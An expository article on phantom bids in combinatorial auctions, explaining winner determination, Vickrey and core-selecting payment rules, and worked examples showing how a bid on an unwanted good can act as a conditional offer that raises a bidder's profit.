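# Phantom bids in combinatorial auctions: how bidders gain by bidding on goods they do not want, and what auction designers can do about it

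## Combinatorial auctions and what it means to misstate an interest

A combinatorial auction sells several goods at once and lets bidders bid on bundles as well as single goods. Governments use the format to sell radio spectrum to mobile operators. Companies and public bodies also run it in reverse, with suppliers bidding to provide bundles of services such as bus routes or school meals. A phantom bid is a bid on a bundle containing at least one good that adds nothing to the bundle's value for that bidder. For example, an operator that needs only a northern licence might bid on the northern and southern licences together. Such bids can raise the bidder's profit, and auction theorists have proposed several ways to remove this incentive, each with a drawback.

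Package bidding was in use decades before there was a formal theory of it. In November 1922 an auction in Alameda, California, offered the 70 residence sites of the Liberty Plant and allowed an "entirety bid" for all of them. Bids on individual parcels totaled $164,243.50, and after an appeal an entirety bid of $350,000 won. *Combinatorial Auctions in Practice* (Palacios-Huerta, Parkes and Steinberg, 2022), a survey, describes this sale and dates the formal theory to 1982, when Rassenti, Smith and Bulfin proposed a sealed-bid package auction for airport runway slots. By May 2020 combinatorial spectrum auctions had raised more than $50 billion worldwide, $44 billion of it in eight sales.

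### Why bidders want to bid on bundles

Runway slots show why an auction might allow bids on bundles. Suppose an airline would pay 10 for a take-off slot at one airport together with a landing slot at another, and nothing for either slot alone. If the two airports sell their slots separately, the airline has to bid for the take-off slot before it knows whether it will get the landing slot. It might pay 5 for the first, lose the second, and be left with a slot that is worth nothing to it. Economists call this exposure risk. A cautious airline therefore bids low, and the slots may go to someone who values them less.

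The auctioneer could instead pack the bundles in advance, but it would have to know which bundles the bidders want, and different bidders often want different ones. Cramton (2009), in *Spectrum Auction Design*, gives the example of 190 MHz of spectrum around 2.6 GHz, for which two technologies competed. LTE needed its frequencies in matched pairs, one for sending and one for receiving, while WiMAX used unpaired frequencies. In 2005 the European Commission settled on 140 MHz for paired use and 50 MHz for unpaired use. Cramton argues that the Commission had no way to know whether this was the best split, and that an auction with package bids could settle the question from the bids.

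### Values, bids and winners

Let $M$ be the set of goods and $v_i(K)$ the most that bidder $i$ would pay for the bundle $K$, with $v_i(\emptyset)=0$. A bidder who receives $K$ and pays $p$ makes a profit of $v_i(K)-p$. The theory usually adds an assumption of free disposal: an extra good never makes a bundle worse, because the owner can leave it unused. In symbols, $v_i(K)\le v_i(L)$ whenever $K\subseteq L$. This sounds like a technicality, but phantom bids lean on it heavily. An operator that ends up with a licence it has no plans for can let the licence lie idle, and the only thing it has lost is whatever it paid. (Where a regulator obliges licence holders to build a network, the assumption is shakier.)

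Many examples in this field use single-minded bidders, who value only one bundle and any bundle that contains it. Suppose there are two goods, $A$ and $B$, and bidder 1 wants only $A$ and would pay up to 7 for it. Then $v_1(A)=7$, $v_1(B)=0$ and, by free disposal, $v_1(AB)=7$.

Bidders usually submit what the literature calls an XOR bid, a list of bundle-and-price offers of which at most one can win. The bid

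$$(A,4)\oplus(AB,7)$$

offers 4 for $A$ alone, or 7 for $A$ and $B$ together, and the auctioneer may accept one of these offers or neither. (The main alternative, the OR bid, lets any number of a bidder's offers win together.) If a bidder has not listed some bundle $K$, the auctioneer takes its bid on $K$ to be the highest price it has named for anything inside $K$. Write $b_i(K)$ for the resulting bid. One consequence matters later: an offer on $AB$ adds something to an offer on $A$ only if it is higher. Bidder 1 would change nothing by submitting $(A,7)\oplus(AB,7)$ in place of $(A,7)$.

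With an XOR bid, a bidder can express any valuation if it lists enough bundles. Ten goods make 1,023 non-empty bundles, and twenty make more than a million. Day and Milgrom (2007), in *Core-Selecting Package Auctions*, call the full list unrealistically long for most applications with ten or more goods. Bidders therefore choose which bundles to name, and that choice is part of their strategy.

The auctioneer then solves the winner determination problem, which is to find bundles $x_1,\dots,x_n$, no two of which share a good, that maximize $\sum_i b_i(x_i)$. Goods may go unsold, and most bidders may get nothing. The problem is NP-hard, meaning that in the worst case the computing time very probably grows exponentially with the auction's size, although Cramton describes it as well understood. If several sets of bids tie for the highest total, he suggests preferring the one that divides the goods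 among more bidders, then the one that sells the most goods, and after that drawing at random.

The auctioneer chooses the allocation that maximises the total of the bids, and knows the bidders' values only through those bids. Economists call an allocation efficient when it maximises the total of the true values, so winner determination yields an efficient result only if the allocation with the highest total bids also has the highest total true value.

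### What the winners pay

Suppose bidder 1 bids 7 for $A$, bidder 2 bids 6 for $B$, and bidder 3 bids 10 for the pair. Theorists often use this example, the smallest interesting combinatorial auction. They call bidders 1 and 2 the local bidders and bidder 3 the global bidder, by analogy with regional and national telephone companies. The local bids total 13, which is more than 10, so the local bidders win. The amount each of them pays depends on the payment rule.

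Under the first-price rule each winner pays its own bid, $p_i=b_i(x_i)$. Bidder 1 pays 7, bidder 2 pays 6, and the seller collects 13. All the procurement auctions in the catalogue of Palacios-Huerta and colleagues work this way, including Chile's auction of school meals for 2.5 million children, which the Chilean government credits with saving 40 million dollars a year on spending of about 500 million. Bidder 1 could have bid 4, which together with bidder 2's 6 would have matched bidder 3's 10, so it paid 3 more than it had to.

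That figure of 4 has a general definition. Let $N$ be the set of all bidders, and let $W(L,K)$ be the highest total that the bids of a group $L$ can reach on the goods in $K$. Bidder $i$'s winning threshold for a bundle $K$ is

$$t_i(K)=W(N\setminus\{i\},M)-W(N\setminus\{i\},M\setminus K),$$

which is the total that the other bidders offer for everything, less the total that they still offer for what remains once bidder $i$ has taken $K$. It is the least that bidder $i$ must bid to win $K$ if it bids on nothing else (a bid exactly at the threshold ties). For bidder 1 and good $A$ the threshold is $10-6=4$. For bidder 1 and the pair $AB$ it is $10-0=10$, because nothing is left for bidder 2. Bidder 1's own bid appears nowhere in the formula.

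Vickrey pricing, also known as Vickrey-Clarke-Groves or VCG pricing, charges each winner its threshold for the bundle it wins: $p_i^V=t_i(x_i)$. This price equals the loss that the winner's presence causes the other bidders, measured by their bids. Bidder 1 pays 4 and bidder 2 pays $10-7=3$. Since a bidder cannot move its own threshold, it can do no better than to bid its true values. However, the rule can earn the seller nothing. In this milder example, the seller collects 7 from the local bidders after turning down bidder 3's offer of 10. Sweden used Vickrey pricing to sell spectrum in 2011, and Facebook adopted it for display advertisements in 2010.

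Bidder 3 has a fair complaint about that result, and economists have a concept for the outcomes at which nobody has such a complaint. Day and Milgrom define it this way: an outcome is in the core if no group of bidders would strictly prefer some other deal that the seller would also strictly prefer. As a condition on payments, the core requires that no winner pays more than its bid and that, for every group $L$ of bidders,

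$$\sum_{i\notin L}p_i\;\ge\;W(L,M)-\sum_{i\in L}b_i(x_i).$$

The right-hand side is the most the group could offer for all the goods, minus the value of what its members already get, according to their bids. The bidders outside the group must together pay at least this much, or else the group and the seller could both gain by making a deal without them. In the example, when $L$ is bidder 3 alone, the condition is $p_1+p_2\ge 10$. The group of bidders 2 and 3 gives $p_1\ge 4$, and the group of bidders 1 and 3 gives $p_2\ge 3$. These last two lower bounds are the Vickrey prices. The remaining groups add no constraints.

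The core always contains at least one point, because the first-price payments satisfy every condition. Milgrom (2007), in *Package Auctions and Exchanges*, identifies the hard case as the one in which some goods are not substitutes for one another. A competitive equilibrium, with prices that balance supply and demand, then typically does not exist, but the core is still not empty. This is also the case in which the Vickrey prices can fall outside the core, as they do here.

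Charging as little as the core allows means charging exactly 10 in total. The payments that do this form the minimum-revenue core, and there are many of them: bidder 1 can pay anything from 4 to 7, with bidder 2 making up the rest. The VCG-nearest rule picks the point closest to the Vickrey prices, by minimising

$$\sum_i\left(p_i-p_i^V\right)^2$$

over the minimum-revenue core. The Vickrey prices of 4 and 3 fall short of 10 by 3, and the nearest point splits the missing 3 equally, so bidder 1 pays 5.5 and bidder 2 pays 4.5. Day and Cramton (2012), in *Quadratic Core-Selecting Payment Rules for Combinatorial Auctions*, report on the use of this calculation in European spectrum auctions. Spectrum sellers who run combinatorial auctions choose it more often than any other rule, with first-price second.

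The number of core conditions grows exponentially with the number of bidders, so nobody writes them all out in a large auction. Cramton describes a shortcut due to Day and Raghavan. The auctioneer computes the Vickrey prices, searches for the group with the biggest complaint, adds that group's condition, recomputes the prices, and repeats until no group has a complaint, which usually takes only a handful of rounds.

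Under the VCG-nearest rule, a winner's own bid still affects its payment. When the local bidders win and each has bid only on its own good, bidder 1 pays the average of its Vickrey price and either its own bid or bidder 3's bid, whichever is lower. Bidder 1's Vickrey price is 4, so it pays 5.5 with its bid of 7 and would have paid 6 with a bid of 8. Bidders therefore still have some reason to bid below their values, but a weaker one than under first-price, where a winner pays a full unit more for every unit it adds to its bid.

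The core also depends only on the bids. Day and Milgrom call an auction core-selecting if it picks a core outcome for the values that bidders report, whatever their true values are. A bidder that reports an interest it does not have can change $W$ for any group that includes it, and can therefore change the core conditions on other bidders.

### Two ways to misreport

A bidder facing these rules can lie about how much a bundle is worth to it. It can bid less than its true value in order to pay less, which economists call bid shading, or it can overbid, which here means bidding more than its true value. Most research on strategy in combinatorial auctions has concerned such lies, on the assumption that bidders bid on the bundles they want.

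A bidder can also lie about the goods. To say precisely when it does, call a bid simple if every offer $(K,p)$ in it passes this test:

$$v_i(K')<v_i(K)\quad\text{for every strict subset }K'\subsetneq K.$$

Take anything away from the bundle, and the bundle must be worth strictly less to the bidder. With free disposal it is enough to remove the goods one at a time, because if no single good can go without loss, no larger group of them can either. An offer that fails the test contains at least one good that adds nothing, and that makes it a phantom bid. Some of the literature uses the name complex bid. The price $p$ plays no part in the test, so overbids and phantom bids can come together or apart. Bidder 1, who values $A$ at 7 and has no use for $B$, can produce every combination:

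| Bidder 1's offer | True value of the bundle | Overbid? | Phantom bid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 for $A$ | 7 | no | no |
| 8 for $A$ | 7 | yes | no |
| 6 for $AB$ | 7 | no | yes |
| 9 for $AB$ | 7 | yes | yes |

Bidder 1 does not want $B$, but it cannot lose money by offering 6 for $AB$, because the pair is worth 7 to it and it will never pay more than 6. The XOR bid $(A,4)\oplus(AB,7)$ is equally safe, although it offers 3 more for the pair than for $A$ alone and $B$ is worth nothing to bidder 1. Neither bid offers more for a bundle than it is worth to bidder 1. A bidder can therefore place phantom bids without ever bidding above value, and even if an auctioneer could forbid overbids, phantom bids would remain possible.

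Whether a good adds value depends on the bundle around it. Day and Milgrom give an example with two identical items and a bidder who would pay 10 for either one and still only 10 for both. This bidder values each item on its own, but a bid on the pair is a phantom bid because the second item adds nothing to the first. In the earlier example, good $A$ alone is worth nothing to bidder 3, the global bidder, but removing $A$ from the pair removes all its value, so bidder 3's offer of 10 is a simple bid.

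Offering more for an extra good than the good is worth can also be innocent. Suppose a bidder values $A$ at 6 and $AB$ at 9, so that $B$ is worth 3 to it once it has $A$. The auction uses the first-price rule, and the bidder has one rival. With probability one half the rival will bid 4 on $B$ alone, and with probability one half it will bid 6 on the pair. Consider the bid

$$(A,2.2)\oplus(AB,6.1).$$

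If the rival bids 4 on $B$, the two bidders share the goods, since $2.2+4=6.2$ beats 6.1, and the bidder earns a profit of 3.8. If the rival bids 6 on the pair, the bidder's bid of 6.1 wins both goods, for a profit of 2.9. The average profit is 3.35, and the bidder can bring it close to 3.5 by narrowing the margins over the rival's bids.

Suppose the bidder may add no more than 3 to its bid when it adds $B$. If it offers less than 6 for the pair, it cannot win at a profit against the rival's bid of 6, so it profits only half the time, by at most 6, for an average of at most 3. If it offers 6 or more for the pair, it must offer at least 3 for $A$, which caps its profit at 3 in either case. So the best reply does raise the bid by nearly 4 for a good worth 3, because the bidder makes a smaller profit on the pair than on $A$ alone and wants the pair only when the rival leaves it no cheaper way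 to win. The bidder has shaded its two offers by different amounts. Since every offer stays below the value of its bundle and every good in every bundle adds value, this is neither overbidding nor phantom bidding by the definitions above.

That example shows how narrow the definition of a phantom bid is. It covers only bids in which the added good is worth exactly nothing to the bidder, so it excludes a bidder who has some slight use for $B$ but behaves in much the same way. The narrowness is deliberate, since nobody can explain a bid on a worthless good as ordinary demand. The definition also depends on values that only the bidder knows. An auctioneer who receives $(A,4)\oplus(AB,7)$ cannot tell from that bid alone whether it comes from bidder 1 or from someone to whom $B$ is worth 3 or more.

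Bidders place phantom bids with different hopes. Some want the bid to win in certain circumstances: the bidder gets the good it needs, takes the worthless one along with it, and leaves that one idle. In other cases the bidder hopes to lose, and uses the bid to change what somebody else pays or to keep its own options open. Cramton reports a practice of this second sort, called parking, from ascending spectrum auctions. Their rules take bidding rights away from anyone who stops bidding, so a bidder keeps its rights alive by bidding on licences it does not want and later moves to those it does. The dangers differ accordingly. A bidder who hopes to win risks paying too much, while a bidder who hopes to lose may find itself the owner of something useless. (Outside this literature, "phantom bid" also names a bid that an auctioneer invents to drive up the price, or a sham bid placed by members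 of a bidding ring, and both are different subjects.)

### The claim that package bidding is easy

Designers of these auctions have tended to promise bidders that they need not worry about any of this. Cramton made the promise for what is now known as the combinatorial clock auction, in which bidders first state the package they want at rising prices and then submit sealed package bids. He wrote that the older ascending format had simple rules but horribly complicated strategies, while the new one had complicated rules "carefully constructed to make participation especially easy". The auctioneer would do the optimisation, and bidders would mostly have to value the packages they could realistically win. Regulators made the same promise. *Bidding Complexities in the Combinatorial Clock Auction* (2017), a chapter written from the bidders' side, quotes a regulator's claim that the format "allows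 bidders to use a simple strategy". If truthful bidding is close to the best reply whatever competitors do, a bidder can spend its whole budget on valuing licences instead of studying its rivals.

Day and Milgrom are more cautious. They accept that no auction that always selects a core outcome can make truthful bidding optimal in every case, but argue that profitable lies may be so hard to find that many participants will prefer to tell the truth. They also prove a result that seems to make lies about the goods useless. If the auction always selects a core outcome, ties go the bidder's way, and the bidder knows what everyone else will bid, it can do no better than to subtract the profit it would make under Vickrey pricing from its true value for every bundle. In the example with bids of 7, 6 and 10, bidder 1's Vickrey profit is $7-4=3$, so it bids 4 for $A$ and ties with bidder 3. It then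 pays 4 under either the first-price or the VCG-nearest rule, because the core allows no other payment. A phantom bid would not increase its profit.

All of this depends on bidder 1 knowing that bidder 2 will bid 6. Day and Milgrom note that the equilibrium they build from these strategies holds when bidders have full information, but not when each bidder's values are private. In a sealed-bid auction, bidder 1 knows only the probabilities of bidder 2's possible bids. Suppose $A$ were worth 12 to bidder 1, and bidder 2 might bid either 6 or nothing. The threshold for $A$ would then be 4 in the first case and 10 in the second, and a single offer for $A$ cannot equal both.

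## A phantom bid as a second, conditional offer

A single offer for $A$ cannot equal both thresholds, but two offers can. Suppose bidder 1 submits

$$(A,4)\oplus(AB,10).$$

If bidder 2 bids 6 for $B$, the auctioneer can combine that bid with bidder 1's bid of 4 for $A$ and reach 10, which matches bidder 3's bid for the pair. If bidder 2 bids nothing, 4 is not enough, but bidder 1's bid of 10 for the pair matches bidder 3's. If ties are broken in its favor, bidder 1 gets $A$ in both cases and pays only its threshold, 4 in the first case and 10 in the second. Bidder 1 has no use for $B$, so its bid of 10 for the pair is a phantom bid. In effect, it is a higher bid for $A$ that counts only when the lower one would lose.

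*The Cost of Simple Bidding in Combinatorial Auctions* (Bosshard and Seuken, 2020) gives an example, small enough to check by hand, in which a bidder does this in a Bayes-Nash equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, each bidder's strategy is its best one given only the probabilities of the others' values.

### Three bids for the same good

The auction sells $A$ and $B$ under the VCG-nearest rule. Bidder 3, the global bidder, values the pair at 1 and bids 1. It has no reason to bid anything else, because when it wins, it is the only winner and pays its Vickrey price, which does not depend on its own bid. Bidder 1 values $A$ at 6/5 with probability one half and at 0 otherwise. Bidder 2 independently values $B$ at 4/5 with probability one half and at 0 otherwise. Each local bidder knows its own value but not the other's, and does not bid if its value is 0. The auctioneer breaks ties in favor of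 the allocation in which the most local bidders win something.

Start with simple bids. Suppose each local bidder bids 1/2 on its own good whenever it wants it. Two such bids add up to 1 and tie with bidder 3, so the local bidders win if both want their goods, and each pays 1/2. If only one of them shows up, bidder 3 wins. When bidder 1 wants $A$, its expected profit is therefore

$$\tfrac12\left(\tfrac65-\tfrac12\right)=0.35.$$

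Bidder 1 loses half the time, although $A$ alone is worth more to it than the pair is worth to bidder 3. The obvious remedy is to bid 1 on $A$, which always wins. If bidder 2 is absent, bidder 1 pays 1 and keeps 0.2. If bidder 2 is present, however, the higher bid changes how the two local bidders share the bill. Bidder 1's Vickrey price is still 1/2, but bidder 2's falls from 1/2 to 0, since bidder 1 now matches bidder 3 without help. The Vickrey prices fall short of the required total by 1/2, and the rule splits this shortfall equally, so bidder 1 pays 3/4. Its expected profit is

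$$\tfrac12\left(\tfrac65-\tfrac34\right)+\tfrac12\left(\tfrac65-1\right)=0.325.$$

The higher bid gains 0.2 in one case and loses 0.25 in the other. A bid between 1/2 and 1 is worse than a bid of exactly 1/2, since it wins no more often and costs more. Bidder 2 has no reason to change its bid either. It would never win with a bid below 1/2, and to win without bidder 1's help it would have to pay 1 for something worth 4/5. So the two bids of 1/2 are an equilibrium as long as the local bidders bid only on what they want.

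Now let bidder 1 keep its 1/2 on $A$ and add a bid of 1 on the pair:

$$(A,\tfrac12)\oplus(AB,1).$$

If bidder 2 is present, the two halves again reach 1, the tie rule gives each local bidder its own good, and bidder 1 pays 1/2. If bidder 2 is absent, bidder 1 wins both goods for 1 and leaves $B$ idle. The expected profit is

$$\tfrac12\left(\tfrac65-\tfrac12\right)+\tfrac12\left(\tfrac65-1\right)=0.45.$$

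If bidder 1 bids 1 on $A$ alone, bidder 2 can cut its bid to nothing and win $B$ for free, which leaves bidder 1 with the whole bill. The phantom bid of 1 on the pair does not allow this, because the auctioneer cannot combine an offer for both goods with bidder 2's offer for $B$. Bidder 2 still needs bidder 1's low offer for $A$ and must add 1/2 of its own to it. The phantom bid also lets bidder 1 win on its own when it has to. Bidder 2's best reply is still a bid of 1/2, so the new bids are also an equilibrium.

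The gain depends on how much $A$ is worth. Let $v$ be the high value of $A$, and hold the other bids fixed. The phantom bid earns $v-3/4$ on average. For $v$ between 1 and 5/4, the best simple bid is 1/2, and the phantom bid earns $(v-1)/2$ more. Above 5/4, the best simple bid is 1, and the improvement stays at 1/8. Below 1, the phantom bid loses money whenever it wins the pair, so bidder 2, with a value of 4/5, does not make the same bid.

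### Revenue and efficiency

The two equilibria differ in only one of the four equally likely situations.

| Who wants a good | Simple bids: winner and revenue | Simple bids: true value of the result | With the phantom bid: winner and revenue | With the phantom bid: true value of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both local bidders | Bidders 1 and 2 pay 1 together | 2 | Bidders 1 and 2 pay 1 together | 2 |
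| Only bidder 1 | Bidder 3 pays 1/2 | 1 | Bidder 1 pays 1 | 1.2 |
| Only bidder 2 | Bidder 3 pays 1/2 | 1 | Bidder 3 pays 1/2 | 1 |
| Neither | Bidder 3 pays 0 | 1 | Bidder 3 pays 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.625 | 1.3 |

The equilibrium with the phantom bid reaches an average value of 1.3, the highest possible for any allocation, so it is fully efficient, while the one with simple bids is not. The phantom bid raises the seller's revenue by 0.125 and lowers bidder 3's average profit by the same amount, from 0.5 to 0.375, because bidder 3 no longer wins both goods for 1/2 when bidder 1 comes alone. Bidder 2 earns the same as before. Bidder 1 gains 0.05 averaged over its two possible values, which equals the gain in efficiency.

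Simple bids can also reach the efficient result here. In another equilibrium, bidder 1 bids 1 on $A$ and bidder 2 bids 0 on $B$ and wins it through the tie rule. The goods go where they are worth most, but bidder 1 pays for everything and earns only 0.2 when it wants $A$. Bosshard and Seuken also analyse a symmetric version, in which the global bidder bids 8, each local bidder has a value of 10 or 0, and no equilibrium in simple bids is efficient. Either the local bidders bid 4 each and lose whenever only one of them is present, or one bids 8 or more and the other bids nothing and loses whenever it is alone. If both add a phantom bid of 8 on the pair to their bid of 4, each wins whenever it wants its good, and a local bidder's expected profit when its value is 10 rises from 3 to 4. The two phantom bids do not interfere with each other, because the two bids of 4 on separate goods also total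 8 and the tie rule prefers them.

### How much hangs on the ties

All these bids sit exactly on a tie, which looks suspicious. When both local bidders are present in the first example, three outcomes reach a total of 1: the local bidders split the goods, bidder 1 takes the pair, or bidder 3 takes it. With a hostile tie rule, bidder 1 would get nothing in that case. It can protect itself with slightly higher offers, for some small $\varepsilon$:

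$$(A,\tfrac12+2\varepsilon)\oplus(AB,1+\varepsilon).$$

With bidder 2 present, the split now totals $1+2\varepsilon$ and beats both offers for the pair. Without bidder 2, bidder 1's offer of $1+\varepsilon$ for the pair beats bidder 3's offer of 1. Bidder 1 can therefore bring its profit arbitrarily close to 0.45 with the phantom bid and, in the same way, arbitrarily close to 0.35 with a simple bid. So the advantage of the phantom bid does not depend on how ties are broken.

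The exact equilibrium does depend on how ties are broken. There is no smallest $\varepsilon$, and each local bidder would rather the other supplied it. The same difficulty arises in auctions with full information, where theorists also settle ties in whichever way makes the equilibrium exist. Day and Milgrom consider this harmless, citing a result of Simon and Zame that the chosen outcome lies arbitrarily close to an equilibrium outcome of the same auction with bids restricted to a fine enough grid.

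The size of each increase matters. If bidder 1 left its offer for $A$ at 1/2 and raised only its offer for the pair, even by a cent, the pair would always beat the split. Bidder 1 would then win both goods and pay 1 every time, earning 0.2 instead of 0.45. Cantillon and Pesendorfer (2006), in *Combination Bidding in Multi-Unit Auctions*, a study of the first-price auctions for London bus routes, describe the general problem that a bidder's own offers compete with one another. They show that the bidder faces the same choice as a monopolist who prices several products and their bundles for one buyer, and who must avoid changing one price in a way that draws the buyer away from a more profitable sale. In the example, the auctioneer is the buyer, and bidder 1 has to make the split attractive when bidder 2 is present and the pair attractive when bidder 2 is absent.

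### The same bids under the first-price rule

Keep the rivals' bids as they are, with 1 from bidder 3 on the pair and 1/2 from bidder 2 on $B$ half the time, and let winners pay what they bid. Bidder 1's options are now:

- 1/2 on $A$, which wins half the time and earns $\tfrac12\cdot0.7=0.35$;
- 1 on $A$, which always wins and earns 0.2;
- the XOR bid $(A,\tfrac12)\oplus(AB,1)$, which earns $\tfrac12\cdot0.7+\tfrac12\cdot0.2=0.45$.

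The first and last figures are the same as under the VCG-nearest rule. Both rules charge a price between the winner's threshold and its bid, and in these cases the bid equals the threshold, so the price is the same. Only the high simple bid does worse under the first-price rule, which charges it in full even when bidder 2 is there to help. The phantom bid is therefore more useful under the first-price rule when $A$ is very valuable. For $v$ of 3/2 or more, it gains 1/4 over the best simple bid, twice the maximum gain under the VCG-nearest rule.

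This calculation holds rival bids fixed. Under the first-price rule, bidder 3 would earn nothing by bidding its full value, so it would shade its bid, and then everyone else's best reply would change too. The next section takes up the harder question of whether phantom bids survive in a first-price equilibrium.

### Thresholds, and what the extra good has to do with them

Bidder 1 cannot see the bids that determine its threshold for $A$, so it treats the threshold as a random variable $T$. In the example, $T$ is 1/2 or 1 with equal probability. Let $F(x)$ be the probability that $T$ is at most $x$, which is also the probability that a bid of $x$ on $A$ wins. Here $F(x)$ is 0 for $x < 1/2$, 1/2 for $1/2 \le x < 1$, and 1 for $x \ge 1$.

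If bidder 1 could see $T$ before bidding, it would bid exactly $T$ whenever $T$ was below $v$, and would earn $v-T$. The average of this profit is an area under $F$:

$$\mathbb E\big[\max(v-T,0)\big]=\int_0^v F(x)\,dx.$$

The profit $v-T$ is the length of the stretch from $T$ to $v$. A point $x$ below $v$ lies on that stretch whenever $T\le x$, which happens with probability $F(x)$, so adding up these probabilities over all $x$ below $v$ gives the average profit. With $v=6/5$, the area under $F$ up to $v$ is $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12+1\cdot\tfrac15=0.45$.

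No bid can earn more than the area under the curve when the rule charges at least the threshold. Under Vickrey pricing, a truthful bidder earns the whole area. Under the first-price rule, a single bid $\beta$ earns $(v-\beta)F(\beta)$, which is the area of one rectangle under the curve. A low bid earns a large payoff but seldom wins, while a high bid always wins but earns a small payoff. The two rectangles overlap, and neither covers the whole step-shaped area. (Under the VCG-nearest rule, a high bid covers a less regular shape, because the payment varies with bidder 2's bid.) The phantom bid in the example covers the whole area, so no other bid can earn more.

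How can a sealed bid respond to a threshold that the bidder never sees? The definition of the threshold, applied to $A$ and to the pair, gives

$$t_1(AB)-t_1(A)=W(N\setminus\{1\},\{B\}).$$

The gap between the two thresholds is the most that anyone else offers for $B$ alone, because the first term in each threshold, the most that the others would pay for everything, cancels out. In the example, this is bidder 2's bid, so the gap is 1/2 if bidder 2 is present and 0 if it is not. Bidder 1 cannot observe the gap, but the auctioneer in effect computes it while solving the winner determination problem.

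Write bidder 1's bid as $(A,a)\oplus(AB,c)$. The auctioneer goes through the following comparison.

1. If bidder 1 gets only $A$, the total is $a$ plus the best other offer for $B$.
2. If bidder 1 gets the pair, the total is $c$.
3. The pair is therefore the better of the two exactly when $c-a$ is more than anyone else offers for $B$.
4. Whichever of these totals is higher must also match the best that the auctioneer could do without bidder 1, here bidder 3's bid of 1.

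With $a=\tfrac12$ and $c=1$, the bid works like a short program that offers 1/2 for $A$ if someone else offers at least 1/2 for $B$, and otherwise offers 1 for $A$ and takes $B$ as well. Bosshard and Seuken also compare the bid to code, which the allocation rule runs once bidder 2's bid is available. They call this ex-post bidding because bidder 1 does as well as if it had bid after seeing bidder 2's bid.

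The arrangement works because adding $B$ costs bidder 1 nothing when it needs to bid high. That is when nobody else wants $B$ on its own, so nobody helps bidder 1 outbid bidder 3. Bidder 1's threshold for the pair is then 1, the same as for $A$ alone. When someone does want $B$, the threshold for the pair exceeds the threshold for $A$ by that bidder's offer, but bidder 1 then wins $A$ alone and does not pay the difference.

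So not every kind of uncertainty gives bidder 1 a reason to bid on $B$. Suppose bidder 2 never bids, and bidder 1 is unsure only whether bidder 3 will bid 1/2 or 1 on the pair. The thresholds for $A$ and for $AB$ then both equal bidder 3's bid, so only bidder 1's highest offer matters. Under the first-price rule, bidder 1 still has to decide how far to shade that offer, and a phantom bid on $B$ does not help. Such a bid helps only if other bidders' bids on the extra good carry information about the threshold for the wanted one.

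### Why a bidder who knows the other bids does not need phantom bids

If bidder 1 knew that bidder 2 would bid 1/2, it would bid 1/2 on $A$ and earn 0.7. If it knew that bidder 2 would not bid, it would bid 1 on $A$ and earn 0.2. In each case one simple bid earns as much as the phantom bid. Both are examples of the shaded bid that Day and Milgrom derive for a bidder who knows its rivals' bids. The bidder bids its true value for each bundle minus its Vickrey profit $\pi$, which is the largest value of $v_i(K)-t_i(K)$ over all bundles $K$. To prove that no other bid does better, suppose $\pi$ is positive and let the bidder bid zero on any bundle it values at less than $\pi$.

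- If it wins, it earns at least $\pi$, since it pays no more than its bid and each bid lies $\pi$ below the value.
- It does win if ties go its way, because on its most profitable bundle the bid $v_i(K)-\pi$ is exactly the threshold $t_i(K)$.
- No other bid earns more than $\pi$, because every payment is at least the threshold of the bundle won.

In the core-selecting auctions that Day and Milgrom consider, the bidder cannot earn more than $\pi$, because the seller and the other bidders would then get less than they could by dealing among themselves, and the outcome would not be in the core. Bosshard and Seuken extend the result to any rule that charges between the Vickrey price and the bid. In their version the bidder shades by slightly less than $\pi$, so it does not need the tie. They also show that the shaded bid contains no more offers than the bidder would need to state its true values.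 A single-minded bidder who knows the rivals' bids therefore needs only one offer, on the bundle it wants.

A bid shaded in this way misstates the level of the values but not the differences between them. Day and Milgrom show that lowering the bid on every bundle by the same amount is the only misreport that keeps the bidder's true ranking of all combinations of bundle and payment while declaring some of them unacceptable. The bid $(A,\tfrac12)\oplus(AB,1)$ breaks that ranking because it offers an extra 1/2 for B, which adds nothing to the bidder's value. Bidder 1 would like to shade by 0.7 if bidder 2 is present and by 0.2 if it is absent, but without a second bundle it must choose a single amount.

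The size of the advantage shows the role of uncertainty directly. Let $q$ be the probability that bidder 2 is absent when bidder 1 wants $A$, and keep all other bids as they were. The phantom bid then earns $0.7(1-q)+0.2q$. A bid of 1/2 on $A$ earns $0.2q$ less than that, and a bid of 1 on $A$ earns $0.25(1-q)$ less. The phantom bid's advantage over the better of the two is

$$\min\{0.2q,\;0.25(1-q)\}.$$

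It is zero when bidder 1 is certain either way, and peaks at about 0.11 when $q=5/9$. The original example, with $q=1/2$, is close to the peak.

Correlation between the bidders' values can lower $q$. Ausubel and Baranov (2010), in *Core-Selecting Auctions with Incomplete Information*, study two local bidders whose values are identical with some probability $\gamma$ and independent otherwise, and argue that substantial correlation is likely in spectrum auctions. If the same correlation applies to whether bidders 1 and 2 want their goods at all, a bidder 1 who wants $A$ expects bidder 2 to be absent with probability $(1-\gamma)/2$. The advantage of the phantom bid is then $0.1(1-\gamma)$, which falls to zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Ausubel and Baranov do not draw this conclusion, because each local bidder in their model bids only on its own good, so their comparison of payment rules leaves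 out phantom bids.

Other work on these auctions suggests that such restrictions can change the answer. Beck (2013), in *Essays on core-selecting auctions*, objects that earlier studies ruled out overbids by arbitrarily limiting the permitted bids. Without those limits, in some settings with incomplete information, every Bayesian equilibrium in undominated strategies involves overbidding, and expected revenue and efficiency can both be higher. Ott and Beck (2013), in *Incentives for Overbidding in Minimum-Revenue Core-Selecting Auctions*, find equilibria with overbids even under full information. This is consistent with the result on shaded bids, which shows only that at least one best reply is simple. These overbids work by pushing costs onto other winners, whereas bidder 1's offer of 1 for a pair worth 6/5 to it is below its value.

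### When the unwanted good goes to waste

In the example, bidder 1 takes $B$ only when nobody else has any use for it, so leaving it idle wastes nothing. This is no longer true if bidder 2 values $B$ at 4/5 or 1/10, instead of 4/5 or 0. Suppose bidder 2 bids 1/2 in the first case and its true value of 1/10 in the second. If bidder 1 submits the same phantom bid as before, these are again equilibrium strategies. To win $B$, bidder 2 would have to pay at least 1/2 when bidder 1 is present and 1 when bidder 1 is absent, so with a value of 1/10 it cannot win at a profit.

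Bidder 1 still earns 0.45 on average. When bidder 2's value is 1/10, the two offers for separate goods total only 0.6, so bidder 1 wins the pair, pays 1 and leaves $B$ unused, although bidder 2 would have used it. The total value is 1.2, whereas splitting the goods would have produced 1.3.

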